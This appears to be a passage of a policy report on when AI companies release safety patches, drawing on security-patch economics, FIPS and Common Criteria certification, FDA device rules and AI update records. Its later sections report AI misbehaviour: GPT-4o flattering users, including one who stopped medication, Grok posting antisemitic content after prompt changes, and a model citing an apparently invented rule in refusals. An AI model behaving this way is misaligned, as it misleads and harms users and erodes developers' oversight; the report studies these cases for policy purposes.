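The chatbot company in the earlier example has finished a classifier to fix the play trick, and its next planned release is six weeks away. If the trick costs the company $4,000 a week, holding the classifier until then costs $24,000, just under the $25,000 for a separate release. The company would hold the classifier if no other fix were ready, but would ship it early if a second fix were ready too. The $4,000 doesn't include the harm to the people being tracked.

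### Waiting to see whether the patch works

A company can have a good reason to wait even if a release costs nothing. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, studied the problem from the side of administrators who install other companies' patches. They advise installing a patch at the first moment when

(chance the patch is faulty × cost of recovery) + cost of installing ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in

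The left side falls over time because other users try the patch and report problems. The right side rises, at least at first, as attack tools spread. The installation cost is fixed, like K, but Beattie and colleagues also consider the case where it is zero, and a company still has the same reason to wait.

Beattie and colleagues checked 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them, and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, but one went unnoticed for 500 days. They suggest waiting either 10 or 30 days before installing a patch, because discoveries of bad patches slowed at those points. They had no good data on the chance of a break-in, which varies from site to site, so the two waiting times reflect only the risk from the patches.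 The sample of bad patches is also small.

The advice to wait works only if somebody else installs the patch first, and Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it would be much less effective if everyone followed it. Usually no one else runs an AI company's classifier, so the company learns nothing by holding back a finished patch. It has to test the patch or release it to a few users.

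Suppose a new classifier has an 18% chance of a fault that would cost the company $100,000, and each week of a trial with a few users halves the remaining risk. The first week reduces the expected damage by $9,000 and the second by $4,500, both more than the $4,000 a week that the weakness costs. A third week would save only $2,250, so the company should run the trial for two weeks even if K is zero.

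Someone who knew only the average delay could mistake the effect of a two-week trial for that of a fixed cost. With the same a and h, a K of $64,000 would produce a release every four weeks and an average wait of two. But a trial delays every patch by two weeks, while a four-week schedule delays some patches by nearly four weeks and others by almost nothing. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) makes a similar point about businesses that report only their average time to fix a vulnerability, which does not show their release calendar.

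The risk of faults also counts against large bundles. If AI patches failed independently and as often as those in Beattie and colleagues' sample, a release with five patches would contain at least one bad patch 63% of the time, and a release with twenty 98% of the time.

### Fixed dates or a severity limit

*Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management*, a later paper by Dey, Lahiri and Zhang, compares rules for deciding when to patch. In its model, patches reach a firm from its vendors at random times, and each round of patching has a fixed setup cost. The flaws vary in severity, defined as the loss per unit of time until the firm installs the patch. If the firm patches on a fixed schedule, the best interval is exactly the square root given above.

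The table applies their formulas to the invented example, in which two new flaws appear each week and each causes an average loss of $4,000 a week.

| When the firm patches | Best limit, K = $400,000 | Cost per week | Best limit, K = $25,000 | Cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 10 weeks | $80,000 | 2.5 weeks | $20,000 |
| After a set number of patches | 20 patches | $78,000 | 5 patches | $18,000 |
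| When all open flaws together cost too much | $76,000 a week | $76,000 | $16,400 a week | $16,400 |
| When one new flaw costs too much | $10,700 a week | $98,500 | $5,600 a week | $19,000 |

Patching when the combined loss reaches a limit is cheapest in both cases, and Dey and colleagues prove that it never does worse than waiting for a set number of patches or for one severe flaw. Waiting for a severe flaw is especially expensive when K is high, because minor flaws accumulate in the meantime.

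A fixed schedule costs 5% more than the best rule when K is $400,000, but 22% more when K is $25,000. At the higher K, a typical release has twenty flaws, so the differences between them mostly average out and elapsed time is a good guide to their combined loss. Alvarez and Lippi found the same for firms that reprice many products at once. At the lower K, a release has only five flaws, so a single severe one affects the combined loss more.

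These figures assume that an unplanned release costs no more than a planned one, but staff may have to drop other work for it, and customers get no warning. Under Dey and colleagues' formula, a fixed schedule becomes the better choice once an unplanned release costs an extra $40,000 (a tenth of K) in the first case or $10,000 in the second. It may therefore be sensible for a company to patch only on fixed dates.

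Dey and colleagues also study combinations, in which the firm patches on a set date or earlier if the combined severity reaches a limit. Firms in Ball and Mankiw's model change their prices in much the same way. In the best combination, the firm waits at least as long, and tolerates at least as much severity, as it would under either rule alone.

Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, simulate two types of organisation. Their military organisation cares more about secrecy, and their financial firm more about keeping its systems running. Patches for the network are rare and serious, while those for staff computers are frequent and mostly minor. When a special release costs three times as much as a regular one, the longest wait in each case is:

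| | Network patches | Patches for staff computers |
|---|---|---|
| Military organisation | 0.5 days | 6 days |
| Financial firm | 3.5 days | 10 days |

Both fix serious faults sooner, as the fixed-cost model predicts. Ioannidis and colleagues chose many of the inputs after talking to practitioners, so the simulation illustrates the reasoning and doesn't measure how real organisations behave.

Costs can also fall on someone other than the company that issues the patch. Ioannidis and colleagues summarize Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang's *Security Patch Management* as finding that the total loss is smallest when the vendor times its patches to match the client firm's update cycle. Otherwise, a patch that arrives the day after a client's monthly update may sit unused for a month. An AI company can avoid this delay by changing a classifier on its own servers, but business customers who need to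 re-test their products would still benefit from knowing the date in advance.

None of these models fits an AI company exactly. Most concern installing patches on many machines, where the cost may rise with the number of machines. In *VulnGym* (2026), a simulation of competing patching policies, the time a patch takes depends on the type of flaw and how many machines have it. A company that changes one classifier on its own servers faces something closer to the single fixed cost in the formula.

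### Monthly bundles of software patches

Microsoft, for example, bundles security fixes for Windows users into a monthly update. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, reports that the number of vulnerabilities fixed rose from 570 in July 2026 to about 620 in August and 972 in September, and attributes the increase to AI tools that find flaws. The October update fixed more than 1,400, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*.

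The formula predicts both larger bundles and more frequent releases when people find flaws faster. If K and h stayed the same, a rise from 570 to 1,400 fixes a month should have cut the interval between releases from a month to about 19 days, but Microsoft kept to its monthly date. This is perhaps because customers plan their own testing around that date, or because each new flaw was less serious on average. Four months may also be too short for a company to change a long-established schedule.

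Other vendors have added releases. Oracle (2026) now supplements its quarterly bundle with monthly updates for high-priority flaws, which are smaller and intended to disrupt customers less. The November update still contained 652 patches. Azul, which supplies versions of the programming platform Java, announced a similar change for August 2026. *Azul to launch monthly Java security patch updates* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company planned to issue a security update on the third Tuesday of a month if a high-priority fix was needed. This schedule combines a fixed date with a test of severity and spares customers most of the disruption of a surprise release.

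### Predictions for AI companies

If a fixed cost determines when AI companies patch, their records should show the following:

1. Companies make few separate safety releases and fix several weaknesses in each. The best number per release is √(2aK/h), so bundles are larger when releases cost more and smaller when each weakness does more damage to the company.
2. Severe weaknesses get an early release, and minor fixes that are ready go out with them.
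3. Companies patch faster when K falls. With costs of $25,000 for a classifier and $1 million for the weights, and similar weaknesses in both, classifier releases should be about six times as frequent.
4. Many finished patches come out on the same day as an upgrade that the company was releasing anyway.
5. When people find weaknesses four times as fast, releases become twice as frequent and contain twice as many fixes.

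Fixing severe faults first is weak evidence for the fixed-cost model, because almost any sensible company would do it. The effect of faster discovery is a better test. Under the fixed-cost model, each fix should take less time when flaws are found faster, but a shortage of staff would have the opposite effect. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models organisations with a limited capacity to test and deploy fixes. If AI tools find flaws faster than staff can handle them, the backlog grows and each fix takes longer.

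The most direct test of the model is whether companies patch sooner when K falls, and evidence from ordinary software gives the model little support. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing vulnerability research, examines 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Automated testing presumably became cheaper over that decade, but vendors did not become noticeably faster. The programme gives vendors 120 days, so many probably work to the deadline. The median also includes time spent writing the fix, which K does not cover.

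The median time to fix a flaw that outsiders reported in Google's Chrome browser fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026, and to between 16 and 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. Lower release costs could explain part of the general improvement. They can't easily explain why flaws credited to AI were fixed sooner than the others, because the cost of a Chrome release doesn't depend on who found the flaw. The AI reports may have been clearer, or the flaws easier to fix.

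## Evidence from certified software and medical devices

Almost no outside rules require AI companies to renew an approval after a safety patch, so evidence about such rules has to come from other industries. Makers of encryption software and medical devices have worked under them for decades. If the cost of re-certification delays security fixes, those delays should be visible in their products.

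### A certificate for one exact version

US federal agencies and many companies buy an encryption product only if its cryptographic module, the part that does the encrypting, meets the US standard FIPS 140. An accredited laboratory tests the module. The US standards agency, NIST, then reviews the evidence with a Canadian agency and issues a certificate. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing and review have taken up to two years, while software makers release new modules every few weeks or months.

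The certificate covers only the version that the laboratory tested. If the maker changes the code to close a security hole, the new version isn't validated. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users, who must either run the patched module unvalidated for a while or keep running the validated one with a known hole. In *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated on 4 December 2026), NIST strongly recommends patching first and validating the new version quickly afterwards, but adds that it has no authority to make that decision for anyone.

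The work needed for re-validation depends on the change. The May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists twelve kinds of submission, and these four matter most for changes to the code:

| Change | Tests | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Does not affect security functions | Those the change affects | Updated |
| Only fixes flaws in the public CVE list | Those the fix affects, plus a reduced set of regression tests | Updated, and the flawed version normally loses its validation |
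| Affects less than 30% of the security functions | Those the change affects, plus the full set of regression tests | New, with a later expiry date |
| Anything larger | Full validation | New |

NIST adopted the second route in May 2018 after two years of industry work, according to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018). Under the rules of that time, NIST also waived its own fee for these submissions as an incentive to patch, according to *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) by atsec, a testing laboratory.

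NIST therefore lowered K for security fixes. It also gave makers a reason not to hold a fix for the next upgrade. They can correct several listed flaws in one submission, but if they add an unrelated security change, they must run the full regression tests and meet all the guidance published since the original validation. The menu-cost model predicts faster fixes after 2018. Nobody seems to have published waiting times from before and after the change, so the prediction remains untested.

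### Known flaws in OpenSSL's module

OpenSSL is a widely used free encryption library. In 2007 its validated module turned out to have flaws, and the Open Source Software Institute released a patch and a workaround. Steve Marquess of the institute explained in Route Fifty's *Flaws found in OpenSSL encryption module* (2007) that anyone who applied either fix would not have a validated module until the validation programme approved the change. Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide* reports that the procedures for such an OpenSSL bug could take four to six months.

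A working fix existed, and the approval rule kept it out of validated products. This is close to the evidence that would support the menu-cost hypothesis, but the approval delay isn't quite a menu cost. A restaurant owner can pay the printer and change prices the same day, whereas the institute had to wait for approval even after deciding to act.

OpenSSL now keeps the validated module separate from the rest of the library. OpenSSL (2025) announced the validation of version 3.1.2 of the module in March 2025 and noted that it works with other versions of the library, so users can update most of their encryption software without changing the validated part. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* lists 57 flaws made public since version 3.1.2 came out in 2023. Of these, 51 are outside the module, so fixing them requires no new certificate.

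Of the other six flaws, one affects only a later module and five are relevant to the validated one. The certificate still lists only version 3.1.2. OpenSSL suggests a workaround for each of the five. One flaw leaks information through tiny differences in how long the module takes to sign a message, and OpenSSL advises against using the module for that type of signature where an attacker could be in the same data centre. Three of the five have catalogue numbers from 2023 or 2024, so OpenSSL probably knew of them before the certificate arrived.

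OpenSSL promises corrected versions of the module in its support policy. After free support for the matching library ends, as it has for 3.1, the OpenSSL Corporation decides when to make a corrected version and which accumulated fixes to include. It distributes these versions through its support services and decides whether to seek validation for them through the CVE route.

This arrangement lets the company batch fixes, and the formula for the best interval between releases shows roughly when it would submit them. With about two relevant flaws appearing each year, a yearly submission is best only if leaving one flaw open for a year costs the company as much as one submission. A flaw that users can work around probably costs far less, so the company would wait longer.

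The formula depends only on the ratio of K to the loss from each flaw. An expensive submission and a weak incentive to fix the flaw can therefore produce the same delay, so researchers cannot tell from the length of the delay which one caused it. To separate them, researchers would need a change in only one of the two, such as the fee waiver.

The users' decisions are even harder to explain. An official may leave a vulnerability open because installing an unvalidated patch visibly breaks a purchasing rule, while an attack may never happen. Some may also not know that NIST wants them to patch, since the agency says it is often asked whether they should. These cases show that users face the choice, but not how many kept the vulnerable version.

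### Most of the wait is a queue

The research project sec-certs tracks modules on NIST's public list of modules in process. Its *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for one Intel module shows at least 341 days on the list, including 250 before the review began. For an Amazon module, it recorded at least 377 days, including 329 waiting for a reviewer. The review itself, including questions to the laboratory and its answers, took about 90 days for Intel's module and 48 for Amazon's.

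Two modules are a very small sample, but OpenSSL's experience was similar. OpenSSL (2023) wrote in October that the wait for a reviewer was generally the longest phase and that it hoped to receive a certificate in 2024. It received the certificate in March 2025.

ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that full certification of a hardware security module, a device that stores encryption keys, can easily cost more than $200,000 and take 18 to 30 months. A submission that only fixes a listed flaw should cost much less, because the laboratory repeats only some of the tests.

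A high K mainly delays minor fixes, whereas a long queue gives makers a reason to submit every fix at once. A fix for a severe flaw then waits as long as one for a minor flaw, unless the agency moves it ahead in the queue, as NIST does with CVE submissions. Lowering K can lengthen a queue, because makers submit more often while the number of reviewers stays the same.

NIST is trying to shorten the queue with software that checks submissions for missing evidence before a reviewer sees them. Celi and colleagues built it first for modules submitted for the first time and left submissions that only fix a CVE to a later phase, so the software will help urgent fixes mainly if it frees up reviewers.

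### Common Criteria and a three-year delay

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Its certificates also apply to only one version of a product in one configuration. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) puts the average certification time at six months to a year, which 61% of the people it surveyed thought too long compared with a product's life. One respondent, from a telecommunications equipment maker, pointed out that cloud products may have a new release every month.

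In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) matched more than 5,000 certificates with a US database of known vulnerabilities and found at least one vulnerability for 362 of the certified products. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. A long evaluation of an unchanged version would produce this pattern. The true share may be lower because the matching relied on the first two parts of a version number, so it could count a flaw in version 5.1 against version 5.1.2 even if the maker had already fixed it.

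Makers can release small corrections through a maintenance update, without a complete new evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that followed the disclosure of a vulnerability in the certified product. One came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and revised the instructions to keep it switched off. Several makers argued that the flaw was outside the certified part of the product.

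The reason the fix took three years is unclear, because the analysis that a maker submits with each update is confidential. Weak incentives are at least as plausible an explanation as the cost of approval. Janovsky and colleagues also found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, which suggests that the makers gave them up early. Only two of those products had a known vulnerability, so makers apparently seldom lose a certificate because of a public flaw.

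Patel (2026), a former evaluator, gives a similar account in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*. He describes fleets of certified products in which some operators have patched and lost their certified status, while others have kept it and remain exposed. He adds that nobody has the job of checking whether a product still matches its certificate. He doesn't estimate how common either choice is.

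### Security patches for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts most security patches from renewed approval. Many medical devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) if a later software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. According to the summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), updates that only strengthen security, without affecting the device's performance, generally don't need one.

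The rule used to be less clear. Inside Health Policy described a 2016 draft as the first in which the FDA addressed when a maker could improve a device's cybersecurity without a new 510(k). Before then, a cautious maker might have delayed a patch, or prepared an unnecessary submission, because it wasn't sure what the FDA required. A clear statement can remove a delay caused by such uncertainty without making approval any cheaper.

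FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*, the final guidance from 2017, leaves some uncertainty because its recommendations are non-binding and the maker has to judge each change itself. Suppose a patch adds stronger encryption to a hospital monitor that sends alarms over a wireless network. The patch only strengthens security if the alarms arrive as fast as before, but it may affect patients if each alarm now arrives two seconds later. Under the 2016 draft, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, a change would probably need a 510(k) if it could create a hazard or affect how the device works clinically.

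Where the FDA does require a new submission, companies have a reason to batch changes, as the restaurant owner does. Innolitics, a consulting firm, advises device makers to plan their software to "lump changes that will trigger a 510(k) together". Batching can delay a security fix that needs no submission itself, if the maker has built the fix into a larger release that does. Makers can't avoid a submission by splitting a large change into small ones because, according to DiMe, they have to consider the combined effect of their changes.

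Even an exempt patch can be slow for other reasons. The maker still has to test it and earns nothing from a device it has already sold. A hospital may not want to take a scanner out of service, or may wait to see whether the patch causes trouble elsewhere, as Beattie and colleagues advised administrators to do. Published measurements of these delays seem scarce. The most useful study would compare exempt and non-exempt changes by the same makers, much as Levy and colleagues compared products inside and outside the item-pricing law. If exempt patches were just as slow, the cost of approval could not be the main cause.

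### Changes approved in advance

Devices that use AI are a harder case because their makers expect to retrain them. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a Congressional Research Service report, explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires another submission for later changes. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes in its original application which changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

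The FDA finalized *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and issued a new version in August 2025. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) stress that a plan covers only the changes it specifies, and only if they are carried out as it describes. Other changes may need a new submission.

A plan costs the maker more at the start but removes the repeated cost of re-certification. The maker still has to pay for testing each change. If a plan costs $150,000 to prepare and each avoided submission would have cost $100,000 (both figures are invented), the plan pays for itself with the second change. If only half of the changes the maker later wants fit the plan, it pays for itself with the fourth.

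Few makers of AI devices have chosen to use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. IntuitionLabs, an AI company, cites an Innolitics figure that 10.2% of new clearances for AI devices included one by 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports similar findings from Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University, who found that most makers don't use the plans and called this a "missed opportunity".

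Low uptake doesn't show that the cost of renewed approval hardly matters to device makers, since the final guidance is only two years old and a maker may not know which changes it will want. But some makers probably don't intend to retrain their models often, and a cheaper route to approval would make little difference to them.

These plans help less with security patches than with improvements to the model. Most security patches are already exempt, and a maker can't describe the fix for an undiscovered flaw in advance, though it can describe the type of fix and the tests that any such fix must pass.

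### What changes when one company runs the system

An AI company that runs its model on its own servers avoids much of the delay in these fields, because it doesn't have to ask hospitals to take equipment out of service or government offices to install anything. The main exception is when a customer stays on a fixed snapshot of the model.

An AI company can also keep selling its system after a patch. The maker of a validated module may be unable to sell the patched version to a federal agency until it gets a new certificate, a large private cost with no close equivalent for a public chatbot. If there is only modest evidence that approval costs delay fixes to certified products, the effect on AI companies is probably even smaller.

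Some of these remedies carry over to AI systems better than others. OpenSSL can leave most of its code outside the certificate because the certified module has a clear boundary. A classifier that runs separately from the model also has a clear boundary, but the model's weights have no separate part for safety. The FDA's exemption is harder to copy. A security patch for a medical monitor can leave its medical function unchanged, while a safety patch for a chatbot is meant to change how it answers. Exempting only patches that don't affect performance would therefore exclude many of the patches the rule was meant to speed up.

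Certifying an exact version of a deployed AI system makes little sense. As Patel points out, a cloud service may never have a stable version to certify, and a machine-learning component's behaviour can't be listed and checked item by item. He raises the option of certifying the process that produces each version. A predetermined change control plan does something similar. A regulator could approve a company's tests for retrained classifiers once, including a limit on how many harmless requests a new version may block, and the company could then release any version that passed. The company would have to keep adding new attacks to the tests, because otherwise its classifiers would end up protecting only against the attacks already in them.

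The queue is the strongest warning for anyone designing such rules. In the earlier example, the chatbot company could hold its new classifier for six weeks to save the cost of a separate release. If it needed outside approval first, and the review took 48 days, as it did for Amazon's module once a reviewer was free, the classifier would take more than six weeks to reach users even without a queue. NIST's advice to patch first and validate afterwards avoids this delay. It suits an AI company particularly well because a hosted patch is easy to reverse if the later review finds a fault.

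## What AI companies' update records show

NIST's public lists include at least some dates for certified encryption modules. No such list exists for AI systems, so outsiders rely mostly on company announcements. These often report updates but rarely describe a safety patch.

### Many updates, few about safety

The largest published count is in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, for which The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. About seven updates in 16 months, or 4.8%, focused on safety.

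If the companies had spaced their updates evenly, each would have released one about every 17 days, and a finished safety patch held for the next update would have waited eight or nine days on average. In the earlier invented example, where K is $25,000, a separate safety release is worthwhile only if upgrades are more than three and a half weeks apart. At the pace The Future Society found, the fixed-cost model therefore predicts almost no separate safety releases, except for severe weaknesses.

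The low count fits the menu-cost model, but it would also be low if safety patches were a low priority, or if companies made many patches without announcing them. A company may prefer not to tell attackers which trick it has blocked. Some of the updates also couldn't have carried a patch. Google had no obvious reason to re-test Gemini's safeguards when it released the Gemini app for iPhones, for example.

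Other updates changed the models substantially. On average, updated models were 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than at their first release. Companies therefore repeatedly released large changes when they improved the product, and either paid for the re-testing or did less of it.

No later count of the same kind seems to exist, but Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies OpenAI's model release notes, allows a rough one. It lists 15 entries from March to November 2026. Eight announce new models or services, three announce the retirement of old models, and two report revisions to OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Only two describe changes to an existing model's behaviour, one improving its writing style and the other making it more concise and less flattering. None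 of the 15 entries mentions a fix for a jailbreak.

OpenAI was almost certainly fixing jailbreaks during those months. In June, it wrote that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also omit larger changes. They have no entry between 9 July and 18 August, although the company replaced ChatGPT's default models on 6 August and published a system card for the new ones. Counting patches from these notes alone would badly underestimate how often OpenAI changes its systems.

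### Why outsiders can't time a patch

OpenAI is not unusual in this. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI providers on 29 questions about what they disclose after release, and the average was 44.4% of the maximum score. Eight of the nine keep a public changelog, but at most four describe changes in the behaviour of an existing version, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. Six report repeating their safety tests for major releases, so providers often make the tests public even when they don't disclose smaller changes.

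None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests is the one in the published safety tests. Replies from a provider's API include a model name, but the provider supplies that name, and outsiders can't check the weights, system prompt or classifiers behind it. The same name may also refer to different versions over time. DeepSeek used "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

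Whether customers can check a model for changes is partly the company's choice. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later confirm that nothing has changed. The scores call for some caution because one person assigned them and a co-author then audited the evidence. They also measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't show that a company patches slowly.

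A second audit reached a similar result. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough to connect a safety test to the system in use. The audit also included four small experiments, one of which repeated requests over 30 days with settings meant to remove random variation. Across the experiments, the models' behaviour varied with time, language and the service that ran them. The researchers couldn't tell what caused the differences, because no provider publicly links its running system to a tested version.

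*The name is not the model*, a post on LessWrong, describes reaching the same model by two routes. Through one route, about one in ten refusals cited a numbered rule that was not in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or the hosting service may have added it without the log showing it.

Outsiders can still look for changes in behaviour. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

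D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with a request x, such as answering it or refusing, and D is the share of requests for which the next version does something else. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test requests, a new version refuses 12 that the old one answered and answers 8 that the old one refused. The number of refusals rises by only four, but D is 2%, and the company can inspect all 20 requests. D does not count changes in the content of an answer if both versions answer the request.

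It can also miss a narrow safety patch. If a patch affects one ordinary request in a thousand, a random set of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of including no affected requests. Testing the weakness itself would work better, but the provider may ban an account that keeps trying a jailbreak. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

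A tester who knows the day a patch arrived can't tell what delayed it without the company's internal records. If a jailbreak stops working 40 days after someone reported it, the engineers may have needed 35 days to find a fix, or they may have had one after five days and held it for the next release.

### Four days of flattery

Companies sometimes publish part of those records after a public failure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model praised one user who reported stopping their medication. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

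OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Staff tested many small adjustments to the training separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated that model for release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every ten weeks. A company with a high fixed cost per update would batch changes like this, but a company might also batch them because one round of training can include many adjustments.

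In this case the batching probably contributed to the fault. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had made the model more sycophantic. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

The update passed its automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The lack of a test looks more like a result of low priority than a response to the cost of re-testing.

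OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The fixed-cost model predicts that a severe fault will lead to a quick change to an outer layer and then a slower change to the weights, as happened here. But the previous model had already served users for weeks, so OpenAI could restore it without the testing a new model would need. The speed of the reversal is therefore weak evidence about the cost of an ordinary patch.

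The changes OpenAI made afterwards probably raised K. It added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even if the evidence was hard to quantify. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle ones, after doing little to announce this one. A later safety patch to the model's weights would also have to go through this longer process.

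*Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, gives a theoretical reason to re-test a model after its weights change rather than rely on earlier results. It proves that tests which look only at a model's answers can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned (behave as its developers intend) after a later update.

### Re-testing without delay

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports re-testing results for an update made mainly for safety, which improved how ChatGPT responded to people in distress. In a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% with the 15 August version to 92.6% with the 3 October version. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

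OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, 24 days after it released the update, so the public documentation didn't delay the patch. The seven weeks between the two versions don't measure waiting time either, because OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts during the work and had to build mental health tests that didn't exist when the August version came out.

The update of 6 August 2026 was a general upgrade. Its system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports tests on harmful content, conversations with teenagers, jailbreaks, medical questions, factual errors, and dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity. Such broad testing fits the earlier estimate that changing the weights costs much more than changing a classifier.

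However, a poor test result didn't stop the release. The larger of the two new models did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate the difference. The new model also did worse than the old one on sexual content, for which the company relied on an additional safeguard outside the model. OpenAI had paid for the tests but still decided for itself how much a bad result should delay the release.

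### Grok and the cheap system prompt

A system prompt is one of the easiest parts of an AI system to change, since a few new sentences can alter every answer. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows what can happen when those changes also get little review.

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the existing review. The company promised to add further checks and to publish its prompts so that the public could comment on each change. It also planned a team to watch for problems around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI had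 blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February.

Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI told Grok over the July 4 weekend not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments. xAI traced Grok's behaviour to a separate software update on the night of 7 July, which had brought back old instructions. The faulty version ran for 16 hours before the company temporarily disabled the chatbot on X, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

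According to the company's account, reproduced in Willison (2025), staff ran experiments on Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. They identified three, including an instruction to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. That line looks harmless, so a reviewer could easily have approved it without a test.

Grok had the opposite problem to the one the menu-cost hypothesis describes. Changes took so little effort that bad ones could reach the public quickly, although xAI could also remove them quickly. The prompts xAI published would not have been enough to prevent the July failure, because the old instructions came back through other code. A test of the complete system might have caught them. It would also have added to K and delayed good prompt changes, but perhaps only by hours if xAI had automated it.

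### Old models that customers wanted to keep

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it was colder than GPT-4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Refines GPT-5 After Backlash, Flags Faster Path to GPT-6*. It withdrew the model in February 2026, despite petitions to bring it back. Quartz (2026) reports that some users called GPT-4o a best friend, and that it had often validated their choices. They were attached to a milder form of the behaviour that OpenAI had reversed in April 2025. Cheaper re-testing would not have led OpenAI to withdraw the model sooner, because OpenAI kept it for customers who wanted it.

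OpenAI now usually sets a date for removing an old model. Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 for three months after its successor arrived in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reports notice periods of 90 days for the model o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5. Removing models on set dates is time-dependent adjustment, and it suits customers who need to plan. But an old model with a serious weakness in its weights could stay in use until its removal date, unless OpenAI blocks the weakness with a classifier or ends access early.

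Business customers can keep old models for longer. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, it left the model available through the API. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service kept offering one Cohere model for 338 days after Cohere had withdrawn it from its own API. Some API customers accept changes instead. OpenAI tells developers that it will regularly update the snapshot underlying one of its models.

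But a newer model isn't always safer. Particle.news also reports that Hugging Face researchers found GPT-5 less likely than o3 to set boundaries on sensitive requests or refer users to human help. Customers who stayed with o3 may have been better protected in those conversations, at least until OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025.

Keeping several models in service can also multiply the cost of a patch. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the model that takes over when a user reaches a message limit. OpenAI gave no reason in the release note. The main model on those plans may not have needed the change, or OpenAI may have worried that paying customers would complain again.

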